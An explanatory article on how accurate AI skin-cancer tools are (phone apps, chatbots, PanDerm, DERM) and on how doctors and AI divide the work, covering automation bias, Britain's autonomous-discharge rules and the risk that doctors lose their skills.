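Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* (2026) reports on a European review that found 420 dermatology apps, 60% of them aimed at patients. A 2026 update counted 38 AI tools for detecting skin cancer. Only 20% of the apps had links to research indexed in PubMed, the main database of medical papers.

These apps often give a level of risk instead of a diagnosis. SkinVision, for example, uses a CNN to rate a phone photograph as low, medium or high risk, and has a team of remote dermatologists for support. According to MDedge, Dutch health insurers have paid for it since 2019. By 2021 it was available to 2.2 million people, of whom about 1% used it.

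A study led by Murad Alam of Northwestern University, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 1 December 2026, tested whether ten AI apps available in April could distinguish cancers and premalignant lesions from harmless ones. Europa Press's *Diez aplicaciones de IA para detectar el cáncer de piel, a examen* (2026) reports that the researchers used images of 193 patients from two US dermatology departments, with each lesion's diagnosis confirmed by biopsy.

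The researchers looked for a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 80%. Two apps met the sensitivity target and one met the specificity target, but none met both. Sensitivity ranged from 42.2% to 96.4% and specificity from 0% to 80%, according to Гоменюк (2026) in *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи*, an article for the Russian science magazine N+1.

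The results for melanoma varied even more. Two apps caught every melanoma, but their specificity was 15% or less. Another app missed all 20 melanomas in the study, as Angela Lamb, a dermatologist not involved in the research, pointed out in ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026). She warned that such apps can offer "false reassurance or make you overly anxious".

Twenty melanomas are too few to measure sensitivity precisely. An app that caught all 20 could still have a true sensitivity as low as about 83%, and one that caught none could have one as high as about 17%. Even so, the best and worst apps clearly differed, and someone choosing in an app store would have no easy way to tell which was better.

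The targets are demanding, so an app that fails to meet both is not necessarily worse than a doctor. The experienced dermatologists in the meta-analysis that Pham and colleagues cite would have missed the sensitivity target, and by the bell-curve estimate, PanDerm could not meet both targets at any threshold. The stronger evidence against the apps is that most of them missed at least one target by a wide margin.

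The harmless lesions in the study had all been biopsied, so they probably looked more suspicious than most spots people photograph at home. This may have made the test harder for the apps than everyday use. But it may have been easier in another way, because the researchers chose the lesions and supplied the images, whereas a user has to find the right spot and take a usable picture. Europa Press reports that the researchers advise against relying on the apps for early detection.

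### Why these scores cannot be ranked against the Lyon scores

It is tempting to put GPT-6 Astra's 42% beside the Lyon experts' 74.2% and conclude that the experts are far better. They may be, but the tests are too different to show it:

| Test | Cases | Possible answers | Standard for the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon study | 1,117 lesions, including rare tumours | Nine categories | Not stated in the abstract |
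| Lynch | 200 biopsied lesions with common diagnoses | Six diagnoses or "unsure" | Histopathology |
| Dolphin and Knowles | 78 skin complaints of many kinds | Up to three of 370 conditions | Two other dermatologists |
| Phone apps | 193 biopsied lesions | Suspicious or harmless | Biopsy |

A different mix of lesions would have changed the chatbots' scores. GPT-6 Astra recognised every basal cell carcinoma in Lynch's test but only about a quarter of the melanomas and seborrhoeic keratoses. If half the lesions had been basal cell carcinomas and the rest had been split equally among the other five diagnoses, its score would have risen from 42% to about 68%, which is higher than the average for all the Lyon doctors.

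Scores also depend on the answer choices. The Lyon study put squamous cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis in one category, while Lynch counted them separately. Claude Fable 5.1 misnamed 20 squamous cell carcinomas and eight actinic keratoses. If all 28 errors were confusions between the two, they would count as correct under the Lyon rules, and its score would rise from 42.5% to 56.5%. The gain would probably be smaller, since some of those answers may have been other diagnoses.

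For the same reasons, Lynch's CNN scoring 62.5% and the Lyon CNN 56.7% does not show that Lynch's was better. Random guessing would score about 17% with Lynch's six diagnoses and 11% with the nine Lyon categories. Lynch's test also left out the rare tumours that made TODIV difficult, although its biopsied moles and keratoses were probably harder to diagnose than most.

To rank the chatbots fairly, researchers would need to give them the TODIV cases with the same images, patient details and nine categories that the doctors had. Asking dermatologists to diagnose Lynch's 200 lesions would be quicker and would show whether the chatbots scored low because they diagnose poorly or because the lesions were unusually hard. Neither test would reveal much about the phone apps, which would also need to be tested on pictures taken by ordinary users.

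## Dividing the work between doctors and AI

The Lyon researchers want doctors to work with AI instead of competing against it. In passages that McNulty quotes, they propose AI as a "safety net and educational tool" for beginners. For experts, they suggest using it to sort cases and as a systematic second reader that could catch mistakes caused by tiredness or inattention. They also want doctors to keep learning dermoscopy, and to learn how AI works and where it fails.

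An AI system that suits one of these jobs may be unsafe in another. The table lists four possible roles, starting with the one in which the AI has the least independence:

| Role | Most harmful error | Measure that should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching aid | A student learns a wrong diagnosis as correct | How well students later diagnose without the AI |
| Second opinion | A doctor gives up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one | Accuracy of doctors with the AI, compared with doctors alone |
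| Sorting of referrals | A dangerous cancer goes into the slow queue | Sensitivity for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma |
| Discharge without human review | A patient goes home with a cancer that no doctor has looked at | Sensitivity for each cancer, together with the share of patients discharged |

Nine-way accuracy, the main measure in Lyon, matters least for deciding whether to discharge a patient and most for teaching, because students need to learn the right name for each lesion.

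As the Lyon team ran it, image-only PanDerm missed about three in ten malignant lesions, which makes it a poor safety net for beginners unless the clinic lowers the model's threshold. It is better suited to second reading, because it raises few false alarms. Pham and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 81.3% for experienced dermatologists. If these dermatologists biopsied every lesion that either they or PanDerm classified as malignant, and the two made their mistakes independently, sensitivity would rise to 1 − 0.143 × 0.30, or about 96%, and specificity would fall to 0.813 × 0.94, or about 76%. Among 1,000 lesions, 100 of them malignant, the dermatologists would find ten more cancers and biopsy about 44 more benign lesions. The real gain would be smaller, because experts and AI tend to fail on some of the same images.

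### What happens when doctors see the AI's answer

Yan and colleagues tested PanDerm as a second opinion in two reader studies. In one, 41 clinicians diagnosed dermoscopic images from the 2018 ISIC test, about 40 lesions each, with and without PanDerm's probabilities for the seven categories. PanDerm's help raised their average accuracy from 0.69 to 0.80 overall and from 0.69 to 0.83 on melanoma. Clinicians of low competence gained 17 percentage points, those of medium competence 12 and those of high competence 6. The high-competence group had only nine members, so its gain is uncertain.

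PanDerm scored 0.81 on its own, so the clinicians with its help did no better than the model without them.

In the other study, 37 readers looked at clinical photographs of 128 skin conditions and gave their top three diagnoses. These included the right one 54% of the time without PanDerm and 63.4% with it. The general practitioners and other non-specialists changed 28.6% of their diagnoses after seeing PanDerm's, while the dermatologists and dermatology trainees changed 12.9%. The readers' first diagnoses averaged 2.83 on a four-point scale without PanDerm and 3.08 with it, but PanDerm alone averaged 3.6, so the readers must often have kept a worse diagnosis than PanDerm's.

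PanDerm was better than the average reader in both studies. The most experienced Lyon doctors were slightly better than PanDerm on the TODIV cases, so using it on those cases would probably help them by less than the six points above. The Lyon team tested doctors and AI separately, so its results can't show how much the doctors would gain from using PanDerm.

Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues found only one prospective study of real patients with usable figures for dermatologists aided by AI, the German study by Winkler and colleagues. Its 22 dermatologists first rated each lesion themselves, then saw the CNN's score and could change their rating. They found 32 of the 38 melanomas on their own and all 38 with the CNN's help, while their false alarms fell from 53 to 31. The CNN alone missed seven melanomas, so the dermatologists must have overruled it on those, and its score helped them find the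 six they had first missed. This is good evidence that a doctor and an AI system can do better together than either does alone, though with only 38 melanomas, the pair's true sensitivity could be as low as about 91%.

A second opinion can also lead to needless biopsies, as the AI tool's did seven times in the SMARTI trial.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest numbers from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly:

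| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The figures don't show how they would have done with no suggestion.

Doctors assessing skin lesions also seem to be susceptible to wrong AI advice. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* describes an online survey in which 50 general practitioners assessed lesions with a fictitious AI tool. Correct advice raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%. When the advice was wrong, only 10% of them disagreed with the diagnosis, and those who knew more dermatology were better at rejecting it. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites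 another experiment in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3%.

Whether the advice helps on balance depends on how often it is right. Let a be the AI's accuracy, R the doctor's accuracy when the advice is right and W the doctor's accuracy when it is wrong. The doctor's overall accuracy with the AI is then

a × R + (1 − a) × W

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner scores 59% alone, 80% with right advice and 20% with wrong advice. The AI helps this beginner only if it is right more than 65% of the time. The beginner would score about 63% with PanDerm, whose Lyon accuracy was 72.2%, but only 54% with the CNN, whose accuracy was 56.7%. An expert who scores 74% alone, 85% with right advice and 50% with wrong advice would gain only about one point from PanDerm. On these numbers, beginners can gain or lose more than experts, depending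 on how accurate the AI is.

Earnshaw and colleagues worry about automation bias because DERM's exact diagnosis was so often wrong at their hospital. They suggest that DERM show dermatologists only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign", but they did not test these broader labels. The change would stop a doctor from fixing on the wrong cancer, but it would not reduce DERM's many false alarms. The dermatologists also resisted DERM's exact diagnoses fairly well. They named 196 biopsied lesions correctly and DERM named 91, so they were right on at least 105 lesions that DERM got wrong.

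Another safeguard is to have doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, as Winkler's dermatologists did. *Navigating the AI tide* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for trainees, who would also have to justify their list of possible diagnoses first. A doctor can still switch to a wrong answer afterwards, but the switch will be visible.

### The British rules for discharge without review

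In Britain, an AI system called DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, already discharges patients without human review. According to NHS England's *Exploring the future*, a device may work without human supervision if it has the appropriate registration with the medicines regulator, the MHRA. DERM holds a Class III CE mark, the certification for the highest-risk class of medical device.

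The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments and technology, at first recommended only more research on DERM. After objections to the draft, it recommended conditional use for three years while the company and hospitals gather evidence. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) describes the procedure. A general practitioner urgently refers a patient with suspected cancer, and trained staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice on what to watch for. If DERM labels it as cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely.

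NICE and NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* attach these main conditions:

- Patients must give informed consent.
- A health professional must also review the images of anyone with black or brown skin.
- A hospital new to DERM should consider starting with human review of every case, and move to autonomous use once it has confidence in its own procedures.
- Hospitals must monitor DERM's accuracy regularly.
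- The company must arrange funding for the evidence and confirm each year that the work is on track, or NICE may withdraw its recommendation.

In March 2026, NICE kept these recommendations but changed the evidence it requires. According to NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies*, a comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of dermatologists working remotely is now helpful for the final decision, but no longer "essential". This is unfortunate, because the comparison would help show how many cancers might be missed without human review. Hospitals now have to collect data both with and without that review.

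Use of DERM is growing well before the final decision. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that all 18 hospital trusts in South East England are adopting it from autumn 2026, under a three-year programme covering 9 million people. Another 25 English trusts already use it.

### The case for autonomous discharge

The main argument for sharing the work with AI is the shortage of dermatologists. NICE cites a 2021 report that counted 659 consultant dermatologists in the English health service and 159 full-time vacancies. According to Skin Health Info, urgent referrals to dermatology specialists have risen by 170% in ten years, and only 6% lead to a diagnosis of skin cancer. NHS England reports that 120,000 people on the urgent pathway in 2023/24 waited longer than the 28-day standard for an answer. Urgent referrals take up appointments,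 so patients with painful skin diseases such as psoriasis also wait longer.

Skin Analytics estimates that DERM could discharge up to a third of urgent referrals in the South East before a first appointment, freeing about 27,000 appointments a year. Stanciuc notes that the same press release puts the share at up to 40% elsewhere. At the Manchester-area hospital, DERM proposed discharge for 311 of 1,230 lesions (25%), so the company's estimate may be optimistic. Hospitals can set DERM to be more or less cautious, which could explain some of the gap.

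Human review is also an inefficient way to find the cancers that DERM misses. An estimate based on NICE figures starts with 1,000 urgently referred lesions, of which about 60 are cancers. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 42%, DERM would propose about 398 discharges, including three cancers. Human review could raise sensitivity to about 98%, catching roughly two of the three. Reviewers would therefore read about 220 proposed discharges for each cancer caught. Reviewers at two trusts overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's discharges. At that rate, review would also keep about 100 people without cancer on the urgent pathway for each cancer caught.

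Review looks more worthwhile in the Manchester-area results. Reviewers there sent 80 of the 311 patients on to a dermatologist, and four of those 80 had cancer. That works out to one cancer found for every 78 reviews, with about 19 unnecessary appointments per cancer. Skin Analytics charges £17 for a second reading, so the readings alone would cost about £1,300 per cancer found at this rate and £3,800 at the rate from NICE's figures.

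### The case against it

A small error rate affects many people in a large programme. The company's monitoring data show that 99.5% of DERM's benign results are correct, but discharging every patient would already be right about 94% of the time. If the 27,000 freed appointments correspond to 27,000 discharged patients, about 135 of them a year would have a cancer. Dermatologists miss cancers too, and NICE's committee found no evidence that DERM misses more than they do. But when DERM sends a patient home, no second reader has a chance to notice a mistake, so Earnshaw and colleagues consider it premature to remove human review.

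DERM may also free fewer appointments than it appears to. It recognises only a few kinds of benign lesion and cannot diagnose a rash, so some discharged patients will still need a routine appointment. Members of NICE's committee feared that others would distrust the result and go back to their general practitioner. A good service in which dermatologists assess photographs remotely might discharge as many patients with harmless lesions, and NICE could not tell whether DERM would be better value.

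The evidence on darker skin is limited. One of the main DERM studies included no patients with black skin, and in another they made up 1% of participants. The rule requiring human review protects patients with darker skin for now, but also means they benefit less from the faster service.

The Canadian Dermatology Association's *AI Adoption in Dermatology Position Statement* (2026) leaves the final interpretation of an AI result to the clinician.

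Skin Analytics (2026) announced certification for DERM Zero, which makes autonomous assessments from an ordinary smartphone. The British guidance describes a system with a dermoscopic lens, so its evidence may not apply to DERM Zero. The Vienna readers' sensitivity was 11 percentage points lower with a close-up photograph than with a dermoscopic image.

### Whether doctors would lose their skills

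Thomas warned in his talk for HMP Global Learning Network that if doctors stop using their own skills to diagnose skin cancer, they may get worse at difficult cases. Zhang and colleagues also call this a significant risk, but direct evidence from dermatology is lacking, and they say long-term studies of how AI affects trainees' diagnostic skills remain scarce. The reader studies of PanDerm don't provide this evidence because they measured how clinicians performed with its help, not afterwards.

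The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied examinations that doctors carried out without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find polyps. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these patients before the introduction and 22.4% after it. The drop supports Thomas's warning, and it occurred in experienced doctors within months. But the study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop, and spotting polyps on live video is a different skill from interpreting a dermoscopic image.

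Beginners may never acquire the skill in the first place. Autonomous discharge could make this more likely by removing many ordinary harmless lesions from the clinics where trainees learn to recognise them. This lack of skill could also weaken human review, which works only if the reviewer can recognise a cancer that the AI has missed.

A trial could measure deskilling by giving some trainees an AI system for a year, giving others none, and then testing both groups without it. In the meantime, Zhang and colleagues suggest regular exercises, such as diagnosing ten dermoscopic images before looking at the AI's answers. These exercises would waste little time if the fear of deskilling turned out to be exaggerated.

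### Whether later models will close the gap

The experts' two-point lead is a weak reason to keep training doctors if the next model can match the experts. Thomas anticipated this objection and conceded that more training images might one day let AI outperform people. But he called the goal a "moving target" because images with known diagnoses are expensive to collect and the classification of skin diseases keeps changing.

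Neither point is decisive. PanDerm learned mainly from unlabelled images, which are much cheaper than labelled ones, and doctors also have to relearn diagnoses when the classification changes. But training on more images has not yet brought the models up to the experts' level. DermFM-Zero trained on more images than PanDerm and scored about the same on TODIV, though a version fitted to the test could plausibly match the experts.

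If AI matched the experts, it would be more useful to them as a second opinion, but whether it should discharge patients alone would still depend on the cancers it misses. Some dermatologists would still be dissatisfied. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, found that only 24.6% were willing to trust AI to diagnose skin cancer. Even for a system that only supports a doctor's decision, 30.3% wanted an error rate matching that of the best-performing dermatologist. By the earlier estimate, the best tenth of the Lyon experts would score about 80% or more, so PanDerm would have to gain roughly eight points to meet that standard.
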